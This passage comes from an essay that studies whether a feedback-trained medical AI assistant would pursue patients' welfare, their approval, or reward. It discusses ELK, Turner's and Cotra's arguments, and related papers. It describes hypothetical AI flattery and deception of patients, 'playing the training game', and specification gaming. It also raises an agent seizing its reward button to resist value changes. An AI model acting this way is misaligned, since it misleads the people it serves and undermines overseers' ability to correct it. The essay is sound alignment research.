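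Under the two-part score, the window lasts until the extra bits from using welfare outnumber the extra bits needed to specify approval. A system that already has both concepts only needs to specify which one to use, so L(H) can be short. Suppose specifying approval takes 1,000 more bits than specifying welfare. In the example above, using welfare adds 0.0447 bits per judgement, so welfare has the better total until about 22,000 judgements, after which approval does. More noise would delay the change, provided the system can't learn to predict the noise. If 24% of the judgements contained random errors instead of 4%, the extra bits from using welfare for 10,000 judgements would fall from 447 to about 200, and the window would last for almost 50,000 judgements.

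The 1,000 bits may be the weakest assumption here. If the assistant already has concepts of its patients' health and their opinions, specifying approval might take no more bits than specifying welfare, in which case even a few predictable errors would favour approval.

In a later comment on the essay, Wentworth also said that most readers had missed a distinction. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less sure about human values themselves, which vary more between cultures. His doubt weakens the hope that a system would learn welfare in the broad sense, including how much someone's friendships or achievements should count. It matters less for the medical assistant, because an infection or a broken leg is presumably as natural an abstraction as a tree.

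*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) questions whether the intended goal is simpler. It compares not misleading people with not getting caught misleading them, both of which require a model of what the other person believes. The essay predicts that a system would first learn to avoid getting caught, because people who catch it become visibly annoyed. If so, stopping training early wouldn't help, since the system would have the wrong goal from the first update.

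That prediction is about a hypothetical AI design modelled on the brain, and the essay reports no experiment that tests it. A language model trained on a lot of text about honesty before it receives any feedback might learn the two goals in the opposite order. Still, the two-part score doesn't guarantee that the better goal will be the simpler one.

The essay also considers whether developers could stop a system's desires from changing in some situations while it keeps learning about the world. This would limit how closely its desires match the flaws in the feedback. But the result might depend on which desires it happened to acquire first, and a vague concept such as human flourishing might extend to unfamiliar situations in ways nobody wanted.

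### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raised a similar problem about a system's answers instead of its goals. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Developers want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal state, on cases simple enough for people to judge.

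Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree as long as people judge correctly. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. In the medical case, a direct translator would report whether the patient recovered, and a human simulator would report whether the patient would believe they had recovered.

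If people mislabel any training examples, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they thought a harder one remained even with perfect labels. Both reporters then fit the data perfectly, so the outcome depends on whatever else the training process favours.

Once the predictor is complicated enough, simulating a person's opinion is simpler than translating the truth. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, but that model doesn't get longer as the predictor becomes more complicated. The direct translator can get longer, because it has to specify how human concepts correspond to parts of the predictor. For example, if a predictor represents a room in terms of fields, which make up atoms, which make up molecules, which make up people, then counting the people requires a translation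 through every layer. The simulator may also be able to reuse the predictor's existing model of people, which Christiano and colleagues considered almost inevitable if developers trained the predictor and reporter together.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers other ways to favour the direct translator, such as limiting how much computation the reporter can use. Another is to penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has computed what the camera will show, since a direct translator could answer as soon as the predictor has computed what will happen to the diamond. But suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe, so the penalty favours a reporter that says what people will believe over the direct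 translator.

In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center reviewed 197 proposals for solving the problem. One proposal was to require that similar situations get similar answers. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a fake picture of the room, more quickly at each attempt, until the picture goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator's answer suddenly changes at that point, although hardly anything in the room has changed. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the predictor's state only slightly but greatly changes what that state represents, so a direct translator's answers could jump as well.

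These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case, and they reported that Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even then. Their work undermines the assumption that the truth must be simpler than people's opinion of it, but it doesn't show that human simulators are simpler in typical networks. They also restricted themselves to plain matters of fact, like the location of a diamond. With a perfect direct translator, we could learn whether a patient's infection had cleared, but we would still need a theory of welfare to say how well that patient's life was going.

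### Training on cases where approval and welfare diverge

Developers might instead try to remove the errors that favour approval. They could collect conversations in which pleasing the patient would harm them, such as when a patient wants antibiotics for a cold, and have a doctor with access to the medical records judge the replies. Or they could wait a month and base the score on a blood test. Refusing the antibiotics would then earn the better score, so an assistant that aimed to please patients would lose reward in these cases.

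Better-informed raters help because their approval depends on more of what happens to patients. Waiting for outcomes before grading helps because the grader no longer has to guess them. If these measures reduce errors from 5% of judgements to 1%, and foreseeable errors from 1% to 0.2%, the penalty for using welfare falls from about 450 bits to about 140.

But the gap shrinks because approval has changed. The assistant's alternative to welfare is now what a doctor with the records would endorse, or what the blood test will show, rather than what patients like. These match welfare more closely, so they lead to better behaviour, but they are harder to tell apart from welfare using the remaining data. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem with each of their proposals for better data. If a person who secretly tampered with the camera supplied the labels, a reporter could simulate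 someone who had checked for every kind of tampering that people know about. Similarly, if the assistant discovered a side effect that no doctor knew of, even the best doctor might mark the assistant down for avoiding the drug.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, the training could tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The 5% in the example above is 500 times that figure. They suggested several ways to reduce errors, including penalising an answer only when another is unambiguously better, training an AI critic to point out how a rater might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most affect what the reporter learns. They thought errors would be manageable if the training process already favoured honesty when the data were perfect.

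Some errors would remain even if the raters knew everything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will mistake a means for an end.

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do in a small model with three states: an ordinary state, an unpleasant intermediate state, and a very good state that the agent can reach only through the intermediate one and can't visit often. The raters know exactly how valuable it is to be in each state, and they rate the intermediate state highly because it leads to the very good one. Given unlimited comparisons of single steps, a common reward-learning method assigns each state its long-term value instead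 of its immediate reward. The agent then stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible outcome. A medical assistant with this flaw might keep ordering scans and never start treatment. The theorem covers only this small model, but it shows that making raters better informed isn't always enough.

Developers also can't collect diverging cases they haven't noticed. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising the misbehaviour people catch can teach a capable policy which kinds go unnoticed. If the assistant learned to refuse antibiotics but kept reassuring patients about symptoms that no doctor would check, the new training would have taught it about what doctors check as well as about health.

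### Reward always matches itself

Reward matches itself perfectly whichever grader the developers choose, and none of these measures changes that. But this match is trivially true, so it provides no evidence about the assistant's goal. It holds in every possible training run, including one that produces an assistant that cares only about its patients. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and this match has probability 1 whether the assistant's goal is reward or its patients' welfare.

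The two-part score gives the same result. "The verdict is whatever the software records" is a very short rule, but it doesn't help Bob predict any verdicts, so Alice still has to send them all. To save any bits, she has to explain how the software arrives at its numbers by describing what pleases the raters, how they use the form and what faults the software has. That description is likely to be longer than a description of approval alone. The extra length is worthwhile only if reward differs from approval in ways the assistant can foresee, as it would if a fault logged a five for every conversation that ended before midnight.

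The argument from behavioural selection is that training favours reward-seeking because flawed rewards penalise the intended motivation. This argument is not trivial, but it too depends on the errors being predictable. If every remaining error were unpredictable, seeking welfare would earn as much reward on average as seeking reward.

For Lewis, a proposed goal has to fit the agent's behaviour, not the verdicts the agent received. We can score that fit by letting the data D be the assistant's own 10,000 replies. The random errors then drop out, because the assistant couldn't have taken them into account. Two assistants could have received exactly the same feedback and still behave differently in the 1% of cases where they foresee patients' mistakes. If an assistant goes along with the patients in those cases, the welfare rule mispredicts 100 replies, a penalty of about 810 bits, and the approval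 rule mispredicts none. If it gives the better advice instead, the approval rule gets the 810-bit penalty and the welfare rule gets none.

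## Must a trained agent have a concept of reward?

An assistant that gives in to mistaken patients might do so without thinking about approval or reward. Feedback may simply have given it a habit of agreeing. Turner (2022) argued more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't require an agent to represent reward, and probably won't make reward the agent's main goal.

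In the simplest training rule, reward affects only the size of the weight update and whether the output becomes more or less likely. Everything else about the update depends on the input, the output and the network's current weights. The policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, so it can improve without any information about it. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, but corrected this later in 2022 because it isn't true of these methods in general. His corrected account is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which gradually shapes the network's internal computations.

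Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot's network, which is presumably processing trash and cans at the time, so training builds up tendencies to notice trash and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button again, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that.

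When asked why the robot couldn't have been thinking about reward from the start, Turner replied that if it worked in a blue room, we could equally ask why it wasn't thinking about blue walls. The comparison is imperfect, because reward depends on the robot's actions and the color of the walls does not. Turner had a better reply to the claim that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

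Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. Turner pointed out that people's brains don't force them to become drug addicts, however rewarding the drugs would be.

### Which properties are candidates?

Whether an agent has a concept of reward matters for eligibility because a property can be highly natural and still be unrelated to what the agent wants. Suppose developers train the medical assistant only on conversations with patients, and it never encounters the ratings log or any description of its own training. On theories that assign contents to an agent's internal states, reward can't be the content of the assistant's goal unless one of its internal states is suitably related to reward.

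Lewis's theory doesn't require a separate internal state for each desire, since it interprets the agent as a whole. But to interpret the assistant as wanting fives in the log, we also have to credit it with beliefs about which replies produce them, and it has no evidence that could reasonably have led it to those beliefs. A charitable interpreter could reject this reading without considering how natural a property reward is. Approval is harder to rule out, because patients express pleasure and annoyance in the conversations.

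*Two notions of a goal* (2025) draws a related distinction between the states an agent aims at and the metric that determines how training changes it. If training stops before deployment, the deployed agent still aims at certain states, but the metric no longer affects it. If the agent keeps learning, it aims at certain states while the metric continues to shape it. Reward is by definition the metric in the assistant's training, but showing that the assistant also aims at reward requires a further argument.

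### Kindness first, ratings later

A reader of Turner's essay wrote a story about how an agent trained on approval might come to refuse to game it. Turner made small edits and accepted it as a plausible course of events:

1. Developers give the agent a reward of 1 when a person approves of what it does, and 0 otherwise.
2. Partway through training, the agent's honest and kind actions have earned approval, so training has strengthened the tendencies behind them.
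3. The agent now wants to be honest and kind. It has no similarly strong desire to win approval at any cost.
4. It becomes clever enough to see that if it tricked someone, it would earn reward and become more inclined to trick people.
5. It doesn't want to become like that, so it avoids such tricks and training never strengthens them.

The last step holds only if the agent doesn't stumble on a successful trick by chance during training. If the medical assistant manipulates a patient once in a million conversations, and it trains on 100,000 conversations, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10%. If it manipulates a patient once in 10,000 conversations, we should expect about ten instances, and any that succeed will make further manipulation more likely.

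The reader who wrote the story also doubted it, arguing that training on complicated tasks should reward trying new things in case they work, and that an agent with that habit might drift into subtle manipulation. Turner answered that the agent might learn to avoid experiments that would obviously change its values for the worse, just as most people are curious about art but not about a life of crime.

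The second step may be the weakest. Patients can reward flattery from the first day of training, and an assistant can flatter someone without understanding ratings. It might therefore acquire kindness and flattery together, and might want both by the time it could tell them apart.

Even an agent that followed all five steps might take control of its reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that such an agent would probably want to control the reward button to prevent changes to its values that it didn't endorse. So seizing the button wouldn't show that the agent's goal was about reward.

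### Agents that consult a critic

Some agents have a component, called a critic or value function, that learns to predict future reward. After the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, a common rule updates the critic's estimate v(s) as follows:

v(s) ← v(s) + α [r + γ v(s′) − v(s)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment and γ discounts later reward. An agent that plans ahead can use these estimates to choose between plans, so the critic helps determine what it pursues.

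Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that training shapes the critic into an approximation of the reward function, but that the two will diverge in unfamiliar situations. His example is people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would favour taking the drug, but they act on their learned values, which weigh against it. Some people with an addiction take medicines that make alcohol or opioids less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function. So even an agent whose critic learned to predict reward may choose to forgo reward.

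The critic will still tend to rely on whatever concepts predict reward best. Suppose the medical assistant gives false reassurance to some patients, 80% of whom don't notice and give it five stars, while the rest notice and give it one. A critic that bases its estimates only on whether a reply is true will settle on 4.2 stars for all these replies, which is wrong every time. It can predict each rating exactly if it uses whether the patient will notice. That concept concerns the patient's mind, however, so this example favours approval over the number in the log.

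This argument applies only to agents that consult a critic when choosing what to do. Byrnes is discussing agents that do this and learn mainly from their own experience. He expects them to be callous by default, because nobody knows how to write a reward function that would give them human social instincts. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO, a common method for training language models. PPO normally trains a critic too, but uses it to help calculate how much better than expected an output was, and the policy doesn't consult it when choosing a reply.

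### Understanding what gets scored

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagined a far more capable system, a model called Alex that a company trains with human feedback on many difficult tasks until it can do scientific research. Cotra argued that Alex would understand that it was a model in training and would know a great deal about its raters' psychology. Whenever Alex knew that the raters were wrong about something, it would get more reward by agreeing with them. Training would therefore push Alex towards what Cotra calls "playing the training game": making its behaviour look as desirable as possible, and disregarding people's intentions whenever they conflict with reward. Honesty could at best get as much reward as this strategy, and only if training never gave Alex an opportunity to gain by deceiving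 people.

Cotra adds in the essay's *Appendices* that varied training may strengthen this tendency. A rule such as "do something reasonable" works on familiar tasks, but asking how to get the most reward can help on tasks unlike any the model has seen.

*Physics of RL* treats the question as a race between reasoning about the grader and ordinary skill. An agent can score well without thinking about its grader, and in the extreme case it could memorise a good action for every training situation. To become common, reasoning about the grader has to raise scores before ordinary skill catches up. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that the medical assistant thinks about its grader in one attempt out of 1,000. Those attempts succeed 90% of the time and the others 60%, so each round of training multiplies the odds of such thinking by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. After about 17 rounds, the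 assistant would think about its grader in half of its attempts. But if the other attempts also reach 90% after 10 rounds, the odds stop growing, and it thinks about its grader in only about 5% of attempts.

Suppose the assistant trains on three kinds of task at once, and its tendency to think about graders carries over fully from each to the others. The odds that it thinks about graders then grow three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and by round 10 it does so in over 99% of its attempts. This assumes that ordinary skills don't carry over as well. A commenter on *Physics of RL* also objected that thinking about reward has a downside. If thinking about reward depends on ordinary skill in each task, an agent may do better to develop that skill.

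Readers of Cotra's essay raised a similar doubt, arguing that once a model can reliably do what people want, training will put little pressure on it to think about reward. Cotra replied that on almost every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about reward and not being entirely forthright. This disagreement, too, is largely about how many of the raters' errors a model can foresee.

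Cotra says repeated successful predictions of the opposite kind could change her mind. For example, researchers could show that a model recognises red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. A comparable result for the medical assistant would be correctly predicting that it would keep ignoring ratings it knew how to raise.

If Cotra is right, a model like Alex will have a concept of what gets scored and will use it. Alex's goal could then refer to reward, but it need not. Alex might play the training game because it wants reward, or because it wants something else and needs to get through training first. Cotra allows that this other goal could be helping people, though she sees no reason to expect it over many others.

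### What language models know before feedback

Before language models receive any feedback, they learn from text that describes teachers marking essays, engineers training AI systems and patients recovering from illness. A model can therefore have concepts of reward, approval and welfare before its first reward, so reward can't be ruled out as a goal referent on the ground that the model hasn't encountered the concept.

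In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) withdrew the argument that reward-seeking is unlikely because agents learn about reward too late. A language model may already be thinking about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen those thoughts. Turner had admitted in 2022 to not having analysed this case. Turner also worries that models may learn from text that clever AI systems seek reward, and then seek it themselves because they believe they are such systems.

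Early knowledge of welfare could help in the same way. Byrnes argues that a language model gets human-like behaviour directly from learning to predict human text. He therefore thinks a language model that acts kindly is probably not hiding the indifference he expects from agents trained on experience. If he is right, the medical assistant might begin its training on feedback with habits of concern for patients, as well as a concept of their health.

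Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests that such a head start can determine which solution an agent ends up with. In its simple model of training, a strategy that succeeds early becomes more common and so has more chances to succeed again. This could favour kindness, flattery or thinking about graders, depending on what pretraining had made common.

### What later training does to an early motive

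If the medical assistant does begin with a motive to help its patients, training might not change that motive. If helpful replies already always earn the highest reward, each reward equals the average of past rewards, so the simplest training rule makes no change. Even when a trick would score higher, the assistant may never try it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without discovering some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward.

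Training might also replace the assistant's concern for health. If the assistant sometimes gives patients unneeded antibiotics and gets better ratings for it, each success strengthens whatever led to that reply and weakens the concern for health. That concern then has only a temporary advantage from having developed first.

A third possibility is that training redirects the motive without removing it. The assistant might still want its patients to do well, but pursue high ratings to avoid retraining. Or a state that once responded to signs of recovery might gradually come to respond to signs of satisfaction, while still producing the same sympathetic words. At some point in that shift, welfare and approval might fit the assistant's dispositions equally well. Eligibility could then determine what its goal was about, and the order of learning would affect the referent only under a theory of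 reference that considers the assistant's history.

### Revisions since 2022

In the 2025 post, Turner still holds that reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues, and predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce an agent that primarily seeks reward. The prediction would fail if researchers trained a system that reliably chose getting more reward over completing its task when it couldn't do both, and that tried to influence the reward signal. Turner distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into its code. Turner thinks most of what people call reward hacking is specification gaming, and acknowledges that a model's written reasoning about reward is ambiguous, since "reward" may be loose shorthand for doing well.

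Olli Järviniemi praised the 2022 essay in a review, retracted the review after other researchers disagreed with Turner, and later reinstated it. He still thinks it isn't true by definition that agents will care about reward, but he now considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

The two sides have moved closer but still disagree, as replies to Turner's 2025 post show. One commenter thinks that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in some coding situations, in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, but he or she doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. Another finds it plausible that AI systems will care about reward itself, and suspects that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime.

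The first of these comments suggests that the medical assistant's goal could also be to complete a consultation by whatever standard it has learned. The assistant might meet that standard by asking every question on a checklist, even if doing so didn't help the patient, please anyone or add a number to the log.

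## Can charitable interpretation or inherited meaning favour welfare?

Suppose the medical assistant tells anyone who asks that it values its patients' welfare, but when a patient with worrying symptoms hopes to hear that nothing is wrong, it says so. We could believe what it says about its values and treat the flattery as a mistake, or we could conclude that it wants approval and that talking about welfare helps it get that. Even if welfare is the less natural property, a charitable interpreter might prefer the first reading. The meaning of the assistant's words, or the function of its training, might also support that reading.

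### Crediting the assistant with reasonable beliefs

Weatherson stresses that charity, in Lewis's theory, means interpreting people as rational rather than as having true beliefs. If someone has lived among deceivers, Lewis would have us attribute to that person the false beliefs that the deception made reasonable.

Williams develops the idea by distinguishing structural from substantive rationality. An agent is structurally rational if its attitudes are coherent and it acts on them sensibly. To be substantively rational, it also needs good reasons for those attitudes, so that its beliefs follow its evidence and it wants things worth wanting. On Williams's version of the theory, the correct interpretation makes the agent as substantively rational as possible, given its history and what it is disposed to do. Structural rationality isn't enough to determine the correct interpretation, because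 Lewis's exchange of equivalent worlds preserves it.

The behaviour of the assistant that refuses antibiotics to patients with colds also fits a desire for approval, but only if the assistant thinks that refusing pleases more patients than agreeing does. On that reading, it also thinks that 80% of patients fare well with antibiotics and 60% without them. An assistant that has read medical textbooks, and has seen patients complain when it refuses, has no good reason to believe either. The welfare reading credits it with beliefs that its evidence supports, so charity favours welfare here, and we don't need to compare how natural the two properties are.

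The same reasoning counts against welfare if the assistant hands out the antibiotics. To interpret it as wanting to help, we would have to suppose that it thinks antibiotics cure colds, despite the textbooks. Colds clear up without treatment, however, so most patients who take antibiotics for them will report that they got better. An assistant that had learned about colds only from such reports could reasonably believe that the drugs worked, and a charitable interpreter could attribute to it both that mistake and a desire to help.

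### Is it reasonable to want a high number?

Charity also applies to basic values, where it might favour welfare more directly. Wanting people to fare well is about as reasonable as a desire can be. Wanting a number in a log to be high, for its own sake, is much harder to make sense of. Golfers and chess players care about numbers, but usually because the numbers measure how well they play. Wanting approval is easier to understand, since most people want others to think well of them and few would call that unreasonable. So charity towards values gives us a reason to prefer welfare to reward, but a weaker reason to prefer welfare to approval. Both reasons disappear if, as some philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold, basic desires cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.

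These judgements come from humans, and it isn't clear that they apply to an AI system. Lewis's own example of a reasonable desire, the desire for a long life, suits a creature that can die. One answer is that standards of reasonableness are objective. Weatherson reports that Lewis believed in some basic, substantive facts about what is rational. If a patient's pain gives anyone who knows about it a reason to relieve it, it gives the assistant a reason too. Another answer is that the standards are just ours, but then the content of an AI system's goal would depend on who was interpreting it, which is the problem Williams found with measuring naturalness in English.

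The standards might instead depend on what kind of thing the agent is. Weatherson points out that Lewis interpreted individuals as members of a kind, so what a state means in one creature depends partly on its role in others like it. The medical assistant belongs to several kinds. As a system that learned from human writing, it could reasonably have picked up a concern for the sick. But it is also a system that developers scored after every reply, and a person raised that way might well care about scores.

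Even objective standards of charitable interpretation create only a presumption, which a system's behaviour can defeat. Compassion is a reasonable thing to have, but we don't credit chess programs with it because nothing they do would fit that interpretation.

### When charity has to yield to fit

Lewis presumes in favour of reasonable contents unless they fit badly. In his example, someone decides to start quadding instead of adding, just to tease philosophers, and that decision makes the ordinary interpretation fit badly.

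We need to know what would make welfare a similarly poor fit for the flattering assistant's goal. Its claim to value welfare is weak evidence, because an assistant that wanted approval would probably say the same. The flattery might also come from an honest mistake about medicine. We could test this by varying what patients hope to hear and then correcting the assistant's medical beliefs. For example, two patients could have the same dangerous symptom, but one hopes that nothing is wrong and the other wants someone to take the symptom seriously.

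| Assistant | Patient who hopes nothing is wrong | Patient who wants to be taken seriously | After learning that the symptom is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants welfare, but thinks the symptom is harmless | Reassures | Reassures | Sends both to a doctor |
| Wants approval | Reassures | Sends to a doctor | No change |

If the assistant behaves as in the second row, ignorance no longer explains the flattery. An interpreter could still suppose that the assistant thinks a pleasant afternoon matters more to patients than treatment, but that belief would be unreasonable for a system that knows what untreated illness does to people. The interpreter therefore has to give up the charitable interpretation and conclude that welfare can't be the assistant's only goal.

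Welfare could still be one of its goals. Suppose the assistant flatters hopeful patients only when the chance that they are seriously ill is below 1%. Let a be the value it places on pleasing a patient, h the value it places on catching a serious illness, and p the chance of such an illness. If reassured patients never see a doctor, the assistant should flatter when

p × h < a

Since the assistant switches at p = 0.01, h must be 100 times a. It therefore values welfare much more than approval, so what it says about itself is true but incomplete. If its flattery didn't vary with the chance of illness, we would have no such evidence that it cared about welfare.

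### What the assistant means by "welfare"

A language model learns its words from people, so it might also inherit their meanings. According to semantic externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as how other people use it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this view to language models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) retells their example. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano (Gödel proved it), even though she knows nothing true about him. She refers to him because she got his name from people who use it for him. Similarly, the assistant's word "welfare" could refer to welfare even if the assistant had many false beliefs about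 what makes a life go well.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to use the word as others do. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. When that person uses the name for the aardvark, it doesn't refer to the emperor. They argue that language models can't have the necessary intentions, partly because a model encodes an ambiguous word such as "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. "Welfare" is ambiguous too, since it can also mean government benefits.

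However, this point about encoding applies only to the first stage of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that each layer of a model then updates the numbers for a word using the words before it. The model can therefore encode "welfare" differently after a discussion of someone's recovery than after a discussion of unemployment. That doesn't prove that the model intends to use the word as people do. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they have no clear argument for or against models having even a minimal intention of this kind.

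The words might not need any such intention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that if a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They extend this to new sentences with the example of a simple program that replaces one name with another. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the words come from meaningful text and the program preserves the sentence structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model could produce meaningful text in a similar way without having beliefs or desires. They think this explanation works less well when models invent names for new things, because no earlier text uses those names for those things.

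If a photocopy of a doctor's letter can refer to a patient's welfare, then referring to welfare doesn't require a goal of any kind.

### Having the concept without the goal

Cappelen and Dever's work on interpreting AI systems leaves a similar gap. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Cappelen and Dever's 2021 account revises the standard externalist theories to apply them to text that models generate. On this account, whether new text is meaningful depends on what someone could come to know by reading it. That would help explain how the assistant's replies can be about health, since patients can learn about their health from them. The flattering replies are harder to explain this way, because a patient learns little about their health from being told what they hoped to hear, and an observer might learn more about the patient's hopes than about their health.

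Cappelen and Dever's later *Going Whole Hog* (2025) defends the stronger view that language models have beliefs and desires. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the argument, models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. But even if every suggestion expresses some desire, it may not be clear which one. The assistant might suggest antibiotics because it wants to help the patient or because it wants to please them.

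Inherited meaning can even make the flattering assistant's claim to value welfare false. If the assistant is pursuing approval and "welfare" has its ordinary meaning, then "I value your welfare" is false. The statement would be true if "welfare" referred to whatever the assistant was pursuing. Swindlers who say they have their victims' interests at heart also use words with their ordinary meanings, and the lie wouldn't work if they didn't.

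The meaning of a word could still carry over to a goal if the word helped determine what the assistant did. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the medical assistant always asks itself in writing which reply would be best for the patient's welfare, and then gives that reply. We would have some reason to think its goal was about whatever "welfare" means. To check, developers could replace "welfare" with "approval" in that question and let the assistant continue from there. If its replies stayed the same, the word probably wasn't influencing them.

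### Functions from feedback

Training might also make a goal be about welfare by giving the assistant the function of benefiting people. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, holds that when feedback preserves a feature of a system because of an effect it has, the feature's function is to produce that effect. The condition for a whole system to have a goal is stricter, because the system must have learned to choose outputs for their later effects over a series of interactions with its environment.

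AlexNet, an image classifier, does not meet this condition, because in training it received the correct label for each image and its answer had no effect on which image came next. A program that learns to play Atari games meets it, because a move that scores nothing now may lead to points later.

It isn't obvious whether the medical assistant passes. Butlin says systems for solving "bandit" problems generally don't have goals. In these problems, a system repeatedly chooses between options with different rewards, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. If we count each of the assistant's replies as one output, and the next patient's question doesn't depend on it, training on single replies is much like a bandit problem. If we count each word as an output, the early words in a reply become input for later ones, and the rating applies to the whole reply. The assistant could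 then learn to choose words for what they lead to. The case would be clearer if patients rated whole conversations.

If the assistant has a goal in Butlin's sense, it seems to be reward, because Butlin explains a system's actions by how they contribute to greater reward. By that standard, an assistant that earns high ratings through flattery is succeeding. But Butlin says the account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The account also makes having a goal depend on a system's history. If developers trained a second system to imitate the assistant perfectly, using examples of correct outputs, Butlin would say the copy had no goal, even though patients would fare the same with either.

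Particular habits can have functions of their own. Suppose the assistant's 1,000 training conversations turn out like this, and that it gets a reward exactly when the patient is pleased:

| | Patient pleased | Patient not pleased |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant helps** | 700 | 100 |
| **Assistant doesn't help** | 100 | 100 |

The assistant gets a reward 87.5% of the time when it helps and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Training will therefore strengthen habits that help patients, such as asking careful questions about symptoms. Among pleased patients, though, helping makes no difference to the reward. It is unclear whether the function of asking careful questions is to help patients or to please them, which is the distality problem again. False reassurance is easier to classify, because training strengthened it for pleasing patients whom it didn't help.

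### Representing the world and wanting something from it

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that human feedback can help connect a model's internal states to the world. They draw on theories like Neander's, which require a state to carry information about what it represents and to have the right history of selection or learning. In a later blog post, they explain that training a model to answer accurately can supply such a history, since an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is.

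This argument gives some support to the idea that the assistant can represent its patients' health. If a program checks the assistant's diagnoses against laboratory results, training will favour states that carry information about disease. If patients do the rating, training will also favour states that carry information about what patients hope to hear. But patients' hopes are also part of the world, so a connection to the world doesn't favour welfare over approval. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument as one on which feedback grounds meaning through the goal of pleasing the user. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that models' representations don't match human concepts, because a model may track whatever features matter for prediction, reward or control.

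Representing something is also different from wanting it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second program could identify whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. That is good evidence that the model represents the board, but it learned only to predict moves, so we have no reason to think it wants black to win. The medical assistant might represent exactly how ill a patient is and use this only to work out which reassurance will sound convincing.

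Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but they leave open whether models have desires. They think the most serious doubt is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, in which case the medical assistant might want welfare in one conversation and approval in the next. Or a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes.

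The second suggestion would explain the flattering assistant well. The assistant tells a hopeful patient that nothing is wrong and a researcher that it values welfare, because that is what each wants to hear. Charitable interpretation is compatible with this reading, since a liar can be perfectly rational. But Goldstein and Levinstein offer the suggestion only as a possibility, and they call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is.

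### Do the designers' intentions count?

If developers built the assistant to benefit patients, perhaps that is its function, whatever the ratings rewarded. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a similar view about the meaning of what language models write. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display can be right or wrong because people designed it to show the temperature. The essay argues that ChatGPT's sentences can likewise be true or false, because its designers meant it to give true and relevant answers and succeeded.

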